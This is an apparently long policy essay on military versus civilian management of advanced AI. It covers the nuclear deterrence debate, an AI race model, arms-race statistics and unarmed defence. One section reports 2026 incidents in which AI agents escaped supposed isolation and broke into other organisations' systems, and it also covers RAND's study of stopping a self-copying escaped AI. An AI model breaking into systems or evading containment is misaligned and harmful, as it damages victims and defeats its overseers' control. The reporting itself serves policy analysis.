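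Sanctions and inspections have had mixed results against nuclear weapons programmes. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and years of sanctions have not made it disarm. Iraq gave up its programme in the 1990s under inspection and sanctions, and the armies that invaded in 2003 found no active programme. But the inspectors got in only because Iraq had lost the Gulf War. Force also had poor results in Iraq, which responded to Israel's 1981 bombing of its Osirak reactor with a larger and more secret effort.

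The world has survived North Korea's nuclear weapons because North Korea can be deterred from using them. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks, the world might not survive even one developer breaking a halt and building it. A halt that isn't backed by force leaves that danger in place. Supporters of force, in turn, have to accept the risk of bombing a harmless laboratory or missing a dangerous one.

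In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) propose a global peace treaty because they think superintelligence is especially dangerous in a world that treats war as normal. A state might use it to conquer others, or the system might fight for its own ends. Pacifists have every reason to want an end to war, and it would remove one of the main motives for rushing to build superintelligence. But a laboratory could still be careless in an unarmed world, and negotiating universal peace would probably take longer than negotiating limits on chips.

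### Defence agencies and the civilians who could do the same work

Armed forces might also protect people from attacks that use AI. A recent example is the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban on the company. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it.

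The ban was already causing confusion. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to ignore the order for now. The NSA was testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. One former senior official said that stopping its use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

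An agency that both defends and attacks computer systems has a conflict of interest, because once it reports a flaw to the software's maker, it can no longer use that flaw. The NSA kept a weakness in Microsoft Windows secret for years to use in its own operations. Hackers stole the tool that exploited the weakness and published it in 2017. The WannaCry attack then used the tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. If AI finds thousands of such flaws, the choice between reporting them and keeping them secret will matter much more.

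The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body, does not break into foreign networks, so it has no reason to hoard software vulnerabilities. Its work includes protecting the kinds of American communications, water and power systems that Chinese hackers penetrated in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. But it knows less than intelligence agencies do about what foreign governments are planning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which answers to the foreign secretary, not the defence ministry. A country can therefore have this expertise outside the armed forces, although an agency that both defends and attacks still faces a conflict between the two.

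IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a division of labour for managing AI that does AI research. Under its plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office that evaluates AI models, would receive at least $84 million a year and could advise senior officials directly. CAISI would share work on cyber defence with CISA, the NSA and the White House's cyber director. IFP addresses its proposals for protection against biological attack to Congress, the White House science office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Intelligence agencies would watch foreign AI development and find ways to monitor computing power without other countries' cooperation.

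None of these jobs requires troops, and civilians would do most of them. The intelligence work is hardest to replace, since a government that can't see foreign projects can't warn of them or check compliance with a treaty. But that work needs spies and satellites, which a state could fund without keeping an army.

In biology, military organisations have sometimes acted faster than civilian ones. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded Moderna's work on messenger-RNA medicines in 2013, years before the company made a Covid-19 vaccine, and an army general ran the logistics of the American vaccine programme in 2020. Civilian agencies could have done both jobs with enough money and authority, but they often lack these, partly because legislators are more willing to fund defence than public health. That is a good practical reason to use the army in an emergency, but also a reason to fund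 civilian agencies properly beforehand.

Congressman Pat Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (June 2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon. Its staff would run exercises on AI crises, plan how to work with AI developers and data-centre owners during a crisis, and look for gaps in the department's legal powers. Such plans would be useful whoever carried them out. But the same office would also assess whether the Pentagon should build artificial general intelligence itself, in a secure, centralised project. Its staff would then have to judge the dangers of a technology that their own department might be racing to build. The NSA faces a similar conflict when it has to choose between getting a software flaw fixed and exploiting it.

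### When an AI system gets loose

In 2026, two sets of incidents raised the question of who responds when AI agents break into other people's computers. On 16 July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them. *Brief independent investigation*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

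The victim, the developers and independent researchers did the main work in these cases. The developers could stop the agents because they controlled the computers the agents ran on, and soldiers would have added nothing. But the delays are worrying, since nobody outside Anthropic learned of its earliest break-ins for about three months, and OpenAI identified its agents a week after their attack ended. IFP takes the incidents as evidence that companies already struggle to monitor new models. A civilian authority with the power to demand immediate reports, inspect the logs and order a shutdown would address that weakness directly.

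A system that had copied itself onto computers in many countries would be much harder to stop. In 2025, RAND examined the most drastic options for that situation, including shutting down the global internet, and found that they might not work and could do enormous damage themselves. Armed forces have some of the equipment these options would need, but no plan that RAND considered gives much reason for confidence. The study therefore supports preventing an escape more strongly than it supports relying on an army to deal with one.

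The American government has begun to create its own central body. On 4 October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The director commands no troops. He coordinates the intelligence agencies, several of which belong to the Pentagon, so his force may be closer to a coordinating office than to a military unit. He will see secret reports on foreign projects that CAISI might not. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the government's warnings, and an intelligence chief whom the president can dismiss at will is less independent than an agency with fixed duties set by Congress.

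Governments also need a way to talk to each other during an emergency. The United States and China announced an AI-incident channel in September 2026, according to Axios. This resembles an early stage of MIRI's proposed path to a treaty, in which senior AI and cybersecurity officials on each side set up secure links. A country whose data centre suddenly failed could use the channel to ask whether the cause was an accident, an escaped AI system or sabotage. That would make escalating mutual sabotage somewhat less dangerous, provided the other side told the truth.

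### How armies have looked after nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best test of whether armed forces can safely manage a technology that could kill millions by accident. In more than eighty years, there has been no accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion. Supporters of military control can reasonably claim that strict discipline, secure bases and clear orders helped.

The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had stopped one of them from exploding. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium both times. The Air Force stopped its routine flights with armed nuclear bombs only after the second crash.

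Warning systems failed as well. In 1979 a training tape made American computers show a large Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip produced another false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a mistake and told his superiors so. People who had time to doubt these systems prevented disaster, and a war between AI systems at machine speed would leave less time for doubt.

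Much of the pressure for safety came from outside the armed forces. In 1960, members of the congressional committee on atomic energy visited bases in Europe and were alarmed at how lightly some American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft were guarded. Scientists at the weapons laboratories, which answered to a civilian commission, developed electronic locks that stop a weapon from working without a code, and President Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe in 1962. Many officers disliked the locks because they feared that a weapon might fail when they needed it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until the 1970s. The Air Force denies this.

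Civilian control did not guarantee care, since the commission that built the bombs also ran the Nevada tests that spread radioactive fallout over people living downwind. The locks on the weapons came about because civilians with technical knowledge and legal authority could examine what soldiers were doing and overrule them. Classified military AI would need such outsiders too, and the government could not rely on the company that made the model to supply them, since the Pentagon replaced a company that objected to particular uses.

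The comparison also makes armies look better than it should, because warheads are much easier to track than software. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber that flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours, until ground crew there saw what the missiles were carrying. Anyone who stole a copy of an AI model would leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

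## What prudence requires when arming and not arming both carry catastrophic risk

A country that keeps nuclear weapons risks a nuclear war, possibly one that starts by accident, while one that gives them up when its enemy does not risks blackmail or conquest. In the 1980s several philosophers argued about which of these risks a prudent government should accept, and governments now face a similar choice over military AI.

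### The argument over nuclear disarmament

Douglas Lackey defended unilateral nuclear disarmament by the United States in a 1982 article, "Missiles and Morals", and summarised the argument in *Immoral Risks* (1985). He compared the most likely two-sided war if America kept its weapons with the most likely Soviet attack if it disarmed, and estimated that the two-sided war would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties. If lives are what mainly counts, deterrence is better only if it cuts the chance of nuclear war to less than a fifteenth of what it would be under disarmament. For example, if a disarmed America faced a 3 per cent chance of attack, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 0.2 per cent. Lackey did not believe that deterrence reduced the risk by that much.

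This belief is the weakest step in Lackey's argument, because he had no way to measure either chance. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only in 1945, against a country that could not retaliate, and the Cold War ended without their being used again. Defenders of deterrence can cite both facts, but one war and a few decades of peace don't show how low the risk is. Counting casualties also leaves out the possibility of surrendering to Soviet threats without being attacked. Lackey considered nuclear blackmail in his fuller work, but still treated lives as the primary concern.

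Gregory Kavka and Russell Hardin criticised Lackey's article in 1983, and Lackey answered them that summer in *Disarmament Revisited*. In 1980, Kavka had described the choice as one between a smaller risk of a greater disaster, nuclear war, and a greater risk of a lesser one, domination by the rival superpower. A government can't calculate expected losses without reliable numbers, and if it looked only at the worst outcome of each policy, it would ignore how likely those outcomes are. For people who can rank the disasters and their likelihoods but can't put figures on them, Kavka proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle, which is to choose whichever option "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". He thought this favoured deterrence.

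Kavka's principle ignores how much worse one disaster may be than the other. Someone following it would have to choose a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies over a 6 per cent chance of foreign occupation. The principle is plausible only when the disasters are similarly bad.

McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, found another gap in Kavka's argument. Kavka assumed that war was less likely under deterrence than domination was under disarmament. But domination is also possible under deterrence, and war under disarmament. Suppose deterrence carries a 3 per cent chance of war and a 2 per cent chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 0.5 per cent chance of war and a 4 per cent chance of domination. Kavka's assumption holds, but disarmament has the lower total risk, 4.5 per cent against 5.

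McMahan's own argument for disarmament has four main steps:

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination, both for people alive now and for future generations.
2. The existing policy of deterrence carries a significant chance of nuclear war within about thirty years.
3. Switching to non-nuclear defence would reduce that chance, without raising the chance of domination by significantly more.
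4. A policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely is better, even if it makes a much less bad one more likely, provided that the increase is not significantly greater than the reduction and the policy has no other harmful effects that outweigh the benefit.

To support the first step, McMahan points out that people who would rather die than accept Soviet rule could still refuse to submit, whereas a nuclear war would kill people who wanted to live. For future generations, he uses an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so eventually nobody alive would have been born without it. If their lives were worth living, domination would not have made them worse off. Extinction would prevent all those lives. Most scientists thought that a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, but McMahan argues that a war leaving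 far fewer people, with much worse lives, would also be worse than domination.

This part of the argument depends on the claim, which many people reject, that we have a moral reason to create happy lives. McMahan reasons that if creating a miserable person is wrong because it harms that person, then creating a happy one benefits that person, and we have some reason to benefit people. But a couple who decide not to have children don't seem to wrong anybody. McMahan also values the survival of human culture for its own sake, so a reader who rejects his claim about happy lives can still regard extinction as a special loss.

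The third step is the weakest, as it was in Lackey's argument. McMahan admits that how far disarmament would increase the risk of domination "is a matter of speculation", but says it is hard to believe that the increase would be much larger than the reduction in the risk of war.

Kavka's and McMahan's views were closer than their conclusions suggest. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), defended only minimum deterrence, which he thought far better than the superpowers' existing policies. McMahan defined a similar policy as keeping the smallest arsenal that would deter a nuclear attack and using it for nothing else. He thought it might be better than the existing policy or disarmament, and that it would be a necessary first step towards disarmament because it would test the Soviet reaction. His non-nuclear defence included strengthening conventional forces and perhaps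 bringing back conscription. His argument therefore supports armed restraint but not abolishing the army.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A country must choose whether to arm with advanced military AI. It faces two possible disasters over the next generation: subjugation by a foreign power, and a catastrophe caused by war or by AI itself. Subjugation counts as a loss of 1, and the last column assumes that a catastrophe is ten times as bad.

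| Situation | Chance of subjugation | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of either | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0.32 |
| Unarmed, rivals hold back | 10% | 1% | 11% | 0.20 |
| Unarmed, rivals race anyway | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 0.35 |

If rivals hold back when the country does, arming lowers the chance of subjugation by eight points and raises the chance of catastrophe by two. Arming therefore has the lower expected loss only if a catastrophe is less than four times as bad as subjugation. If it is ten times as bad, staying unarmed is better. Kavka's principle would favour arming even then, because 5 per cent is less than 11. McMahan's fourth step would not support staying unarmed, since the chance of subjugation rises by four times as much as the chance of catastrophe falls.

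If rivals will race regardless of what the country does, staying unarmed leaves a 2.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Arming adds only half a percentage point to that risk, so it has the lower expected loss unless a catastrophe is more than sixteen times as bad as subjugation. At ten times as bad, arming is now slightly better. The answer has reversed because one estimate changed by 1.5 percentage points, although nobody can estimate such risks that precisely.

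As in Carlsmith's example, whether it is better to arm depends on how rivals would behave. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that China is racing to superintelligence now, but warns that China may feel compelled to if Americans convince themselves that a race is under way. If so, the United States could create the situation in which arming looks prudent.

Someone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than subjugation can ignore almost everything in the table except the chance of catastrophe. They should stay unarmed if arming raises that chance at all, and arm if it lowers it. If racing rivals would leave an unarmed country with more than a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, arming would be better however bad a catastrophe was.

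AI also weakens McMahan's assumption that Soviet domination would not last for ever. If AI allowed a regime to rule permanently, subjugation would harm every future generation too, and a catastrophe might be only three times as bad as subjugation. Arming would then have the lower expected loss even if rivals held back, 0.11 compared with 0.13 for not arming.

Taking AI risk seriously makes both choices look worse, but doesn't show which is better. If the warnings lead someone to double all four chances in the first two rows, both expected losses double and the threshold stays at four. The threshold changes only if the warnings raise some chances more than others. Doubling only the chances of subjugation, because AI might make conquest easier, raises it to eight and favours arming. Doubling only the chances of catastrophe, because AI might escape control, lowers it to two and favours staying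 unarmed. People who fear AI equally can therefore reasonably disagree about arms, because they disagree about how much arming changes each danger.

### Risks to people who have no say

The calculation adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. Lackey noted in 1985 that the five countries practising nuclear deterrence contained about a third of the world's population. The other two-thirds also faced the risk of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the sun, but had no control over the weapons. He cited the legal scholar George Fletcher's view that imposing a risk is fair only when the people exposed to it can impose a similar risk in return. Countries without nuclear weapons couldn't do this, and the nuclear powers were working hard to prevent them from ever gaining that ability.

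Kavka, by contrast, argues that a state may shift some risk onto outsiders to protect its citizens, provided that the outsiders are unlikely to be harmed and the total benefit is large enough. He infers this from an example in which a stick of dynamite is about to explode in your room. You may throw it out of the window even though it might injure someone passing by, and the case for doing so is stronger if your family is with you.

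The dynamite was going to explode anyway, but a country that enters an AI race may be adding to the danger. The comparison fits better if rivals are already racing, because the danger then exists whatever the country does. Even then, a system that escaped control would threaten people in Kenya or Peru as much as people in the country that built it, so a government that counts only its own citizens' losses will accept more risk than the world as a whole should.

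Risks also build up over time. If the risk of catastrophe is 3 per cent per generation, the chance of at least one in ten generations is about 26 per cent. Lackey made a similar point in reply to people who compare the risk of nuclear deterrence with the risk of driving. If a nuclear winter killed 200 million people outside the United States, he answered, American drivers, who kill about 20,000 people a year, would need 10,000 years to kill as many. He doubted that anyone could believe deterrence would last that long without failing. But the danger of being unarmed builds up too. If the risk of subjugation is 10 per cent per generation, a country has about a 65 per cent chance of being subjugated within ten generations. This is a reason to treat either policy as temporary and to use the time to negotiate something safer.

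### How a race reduces precautions

The worked example treats each rival's behaviour as fixed, although governments and companies respond to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such responses, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

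A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, all *n* teams choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, it gains and loses as follows:

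- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
- It might have won anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely. This costs it ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which happens when *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least as large as *en*. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance is 50 per cent for two teams, 67 per cent for three and 80 per cent for five. If the two teams halve their enmity, the chance falls to zero.

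Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ equal to 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows either capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut precautions.

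There is some evidence that people behave like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their choices. But this is only weak evidence about governments, because players in an experiment are not responsible for a country.

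Enmity in the model, *e*, is the inverse of the multiple in the worked example, so if a disaster is ten times as bad as a rival's success, *e* is 0.1. Two teams with that level of enmity and μ equal to 1 would take no risks. At that μ, they would cut precautions only if they thought a disaster was less than twice as bad as losing. Fear of AI would therefore make this race safer if every team took the danger seriously. The exception is a race in which recklessness matters much more than skill. If μ is only 0.1, two teams with *e* at 0.1 still face a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

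*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Fudenberg and Koh, who modelled two firms choosing how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low and do not race if it is high. Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and his colleagues found that ignorance about capabilities makes a race safer, but the teams in their model compete only once and have no agreement to monitor. Openness is likely to help more when rivals are trying to slow down together.

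Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Accepting ten extra percentage points of catastrophe risk to remove forty points of subjugation risk makes sense only if catastrophe is less than four times as bad as subjugation.

The model doesn't clearly favour or oppose Amodei's coalition of democracies. If members pooled their work, there would be fewer teams, which should reduce the danger. But a powerful coalition might frighten the countries outside it and so increase enmity. Merging five teams into two while raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 would reduce the chance of disaster only from 60 to 50 per cent.

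The model also doesn't let teams attack one another, sign a treaty or refuse to race. It explains why careful people might cut precautions, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle holds that a serious threat can justify protective action before anyone has proved that it is real. Opponents of an AI race often rely on this idea. The article on the triple risk argues that even someone who thinks the experts are probably wrong would be foolish to ignore their warnings about losing control of AI.

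Supporters of arming can reason the same way about a hostile state. Kavka wanted nuclear deterrence to work even against leaders willing to take great risks. Western democracies had been slow to recognise the threat from Hitler, and he thought a similar delay in a nuclear world could be catastrophic. Someone who favours military AI can likewise argue that a country must prepare before it is certain of a rival's intentions.

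Each side applies precaution to one danger and tends to overlook how its remedy affects the other danger. A strict rule against any policy that might lead to catastrophe would forbid both choices in the worked example, since even the unarmed country faces a 1 per cent chance of one. Choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome doesn't help either, because both policies have the same worst outcome.

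Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of AI was itself a reason to race. Like Amodei, he wanted to spend part of a lead on safety, and he expected the United States then to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The article on the triple risk replies that he assumes China would not start a preventive war before America got that far, and that an American government would want such a regime. The article sees little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about whether superintelligence would do what people intend, and it adds that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. An appeal to caution can't resolve these disagreements, because they are about how governments would behave.

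Caution is more useful when a country considers which mistakes it could correct. Nobody can reverse extinction, but a government that pauses a dangerous project can restart it if a rival refuses to pause too. McMahan recommended a small nuclear arsenal partly because the United States could learn from the Soviet response before going further. A country far ahead in AI could likewise pause for six months and watch what its rivals did, but a country only three months ahead might lose its lead for good by doing so.

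## Whether armed strength keeps a country safe

Political scientists' findings about armed and unarmed countries can inform estimates of how much safer an army makes a country, but none of that evidence comes from countries armed with advanced AI.

### Arms races and war

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Wallace measured how fast each side in 99 international disputes had been building up its forces beforehand. He multiplied the two rates, so that only rapid growth on both sides should give a high score. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

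*Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (Diehl, 1983) criticised Wallace's index and tried to reproduce his result. *Simple Tests for Arms Races War*, a lesson Miller (2025) wrote for his students, explains that Wallace never published the index, and that it would probably have picked up cases in which only one side was arming. Most of Wallace's evidence also came from the two world wars, which he split into many separate pairs of enemies. When Diehl corrected for such problems, the difference became too small to rule out chance.

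Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, combined different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes and found that arms races were linked to war in every combination. She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. Miller's test used newer data on confrontations between rival states and counted a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people died.

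| Study | Ended in war after an arms race | Ended in war without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, one of several tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Excluding Wallace's figures, confrontations that follow an arms race are two or three times as likely as others to become wars, but about three-quarters of them do not. In Miller's data, 180 of the 200 wars did not follow a mutual build-up. Even if every arms race had caused the war that followed it, preventing arms races would have prevented only a tenth of these wars.

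All four studies start with disputes, so they leave out any build-up that deterred a rival from starting one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, addressed this problem by identifying arms races between rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars. This is the strongest statistical evidence against the idea that matching a rival's build-up keeps the peace.

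Miller's finding that war follows arms races more often than other disputes doesn't show that arms races cause wars, because countries also arm when they expect one. Suppose that 1,000 disputes include 100 bitter ones, with a 30 per cent chance of war, and 900 mild ones, with a 5 per cent chance. Both sides arm in half of the bitter disputes and in one in twenty of the mild ones, and arming has no effect on the chance of war. War will then follow about 18 per cent of the arms races and 6 per cent of the other disputes, which is close to what Miller found. Even if arming lowered the chance of war in the bitter disputes from 30 to 25 per cent, war would still follow about 16 per cent of the arms races.

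Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research into whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Sample (2016), in *Anticipating War?*, examined whether states simply arm for wars they can see coming. She found that they do, at least in quarrels over territory, but only after relations have worsened over a long period. On her account, earlier build-ups are among the policies that make relations worse. This seems a reasonable reading of the history, but it rests on judging what leaders expected and why.

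An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks argues, like Ackerman, that weakness invites attack, and claims that weakness explains every war that followed a build-up. This historical claim is hard to test, because a country that has just been attacked nearly always looks too weak in hindsight. But the article also warns that a poorly defended Taiwan would tempt China to seize it quickly, and that warning does not depend on the historical claim.

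### Strength without a race

A country can also be strong without a rival matching it. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) studied military spending in 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher spending reduces conflict, including between pairs of states. The effect is larger for democracies, which are less likely to use force offensively. Across countries, however, the reduction comes mainly from fewer internal conflicts with armed groups, and even sharp increases in spending bring "only modest gains in deterrence".

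This result supports Amodei's view that arms are safer in democratic hands, but it lends less support to his argument for predominance. If large increases in spending add only a little deterrence, the extra safety from being far ahead has to come from something special about AI. The result also conflicts less with the arms-race studies than it might seem to, because extra spending may help a country if its rivals don't respond but endanger it if they do.

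RAND research on American forces abroad found a similar trade-off, with fewer wars between states where American troops were nearby but more threats and displays of force. RAND's *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* found the clearest deterrent effect from heavy ground forces stationed near an adversary but not on its border. According to Stars and Stripes' *Armor units outperform airborne, Air Force and Navy in deterring aggression overseas*, no crisis in RAND's records turned into a major confrontation or war after the United States sent ground forces.

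The US government chooses where to send its soldiers, however, and may avoid crises it expects to get out of hand. The Cato Institute's *Do US Bases Overseas Create Peace?*, which is sceptical of foreign bases, points out that RAND's researchers concede their model of troop presence can't determine causation. The findings also concern tanks and troops that an adversary can see and count, whereas a lead in AI would be much harder to display.

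### Resistance without weapons

Dobos's suggestion of civilian defence draws on research by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, whose *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The non-violent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. When governments cracked down, non-violent campaigns were six times as likely to succeed as violent ones.

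Non-violent revolutions still succeed more often than violent ones, but both now succeed less often than they did. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of non-violent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 65 per cent in the 1990s, and that the success rate of violent ones had fallen to about 8 per cent. She suggested that recent movements were smaller and relied too heavily on street demonstrations, and that governments had learned how to divide them and watch them online.

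Finlay's point that insurgents are weaker than regular armies is one reason not to apply these figures to national defence. Another is the kind of opponent the campaigns faced. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or liberate territory. Only some of them faced a foreign occupier, which can be harder to pressure than a local dictator because its soldiers have no relatives in the crowd and it collects its taxes elsewhere.

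The American political scientist Gene Sharp worked out a detailed plan for the kind of defence Dobos considers. Sharp called it civilian-based defence. It rests on the idea that rulers depend on the people they rule to run offices, factories, schools and railways. After training, officials would ignore an invader's orders, workers would strike, teachers would refuse to teach its propaganda, and everyone would try to persuade its soldiers to disobey. An invader that expects this may decide the country isn't worth taking.

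Unlike an army, unarmed resistance does little to make invasion difficult, so it has to make occupation almost worthless. Suppose an invader values a territory at 100 and can take it from an unarmed country at a cost of 20. Resistance deters the invasion only if the invader expects it to destroy more than four-fifths of the territory's value.

Unarmed resistance has had some success against occupiers. In Norway in 1942, most teachers refused to join a Nazi teachers' organisation, and the collaborationist government gave up its plan even after sending hundreds of them to camps in the Arctic. But the teachers did not end the occupation. In Czechoslovakia in 1968, unarmed citizens argued with Soviet tank crews, hid politicians and took down road signs. With almost no advance preparation, they delayed the return of hardline rule for about eight months, but they could not prevent it.

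If AI lets rulers manage without people's cooperation, as Amodei fears, it would weaken Sharp's plan too. Cameras and phone records can identify organisers before a strike begins, and software can do some of the work that officials and clerks refuse to do. An invader who wants a country's ports or minerals may eventually need hardly any of its people.

Today's occupiers still need many people, and nobody has shown how much of the recent fall in success rates is due to surveillance. A government could also prepare for surveillance by training people to organise without phones and by holding less information about its citizens, since an invader would capture the records. In 1943, the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population register, which the Germans were using to hunt for Jews, but most of the cards survived, and copies of a digital register would be even harder to destroy.

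### Costa Rica

Costa Rica is the best-known country without an army. Its leader, José Figueres, announced the abolition on 1 December 1948, after a short civil war. Politics mattered more than pacifism in the decision, as the subtitle of QCostarica's *Costa Rica celebrates 76th anniversary of the abolition of the army* (2024) makes clear. *A Farewell to Arms* (Abarca and Ramírez-Varas, 2025) explains that the new government had wanted to rebuild its forces, but the United States was reluctant to sell it weapons while Figueres supported a campaign to overthrow neighbouring dictators, and the army opposed his economic plans.

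Abarca and Ramírez-Varas estimate what would have happened if Costa Rica had not taken this path. They compare it with a "synthetic" Costa Rica, an average of other Latin American countries weighted to resemble the real one between 1920 and 1949 on measures such as school enrolment, trade and the number of cars. From 1950 to 2010, income per head grew by 2.28 per cent a year in the real country and by 1.46 per cent in the synthetic one. At those rates, income doubles about every 30 years instead of every 49. Other ways of making the comparison give a gain of about 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a year.

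The study does not isolate the effect of abolishing the army. The civil war ended at about the same time, a new constitution limited the president's power, and the government spent more on roads, schools and health. The researchers argue that these reforms lasted because there was no army to overthrow them. In their data, Latin America has had 97 coups and attempted coups since 1951, only one of them in Costa Rica. But Mexico had none and Uruguay had one, and both kept their armies.

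Another doubt is that more than 80 per cent of the synthetic Costa Rica consists of other Central American countries, several of which later had civil wars, so part of the gap may reflect those wars. Costa Rica was also unusual before 1948. According to Americas Quarterly, its elite sidelined the army after a dictatorship fell in 1919, cutting the army's budget and electing seven civilian presidents in a row. Abolition probably helped Costa Rica, but a country with a powerful army and no such tradition could not expect the same result.

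Costa Rica's security has depended on other countries' armies. Exiled opponents of its government invaded from Nicaragua in December 1948 and January 1955, with help from the Nicaraguan dictator Anastasio Somoza. Both times the government invoked the Rio Treaty, under which an attack on one American state counts as an attack on all of them. In 1955 the United States also sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. Abarca and Ramírez-Varas conclude that without the treaty the invasions would have succeeded.

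Costa Rica still relies on a small civil guard and on treaties with other countries, according to The Tico Times' *No Army in Costa Rica* (2025). Truthdig's *The Persistent Myth of Costa Rica’s Demilitarization* argues that the country's demilitarisation is partly a myth because its police have a long military tradition. Iceland has no army either, but it belongs to NATO. If every country in the Americas had copied Costa Rica in 1948, none could have sent the help promised under the treaty, but Somoza would also have had no army to lend to the invaders.

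### Ukraine

Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons in return for promises and later had to fight. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles with over 1,800 warheads, and some 2,600 smaller nuclear weapons, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). It surrendered them under the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, not to attack it, and to call on the United Nations if it became a victim of aggression (Encyclopedia of Ukraine, *Budapest Memorandum*).

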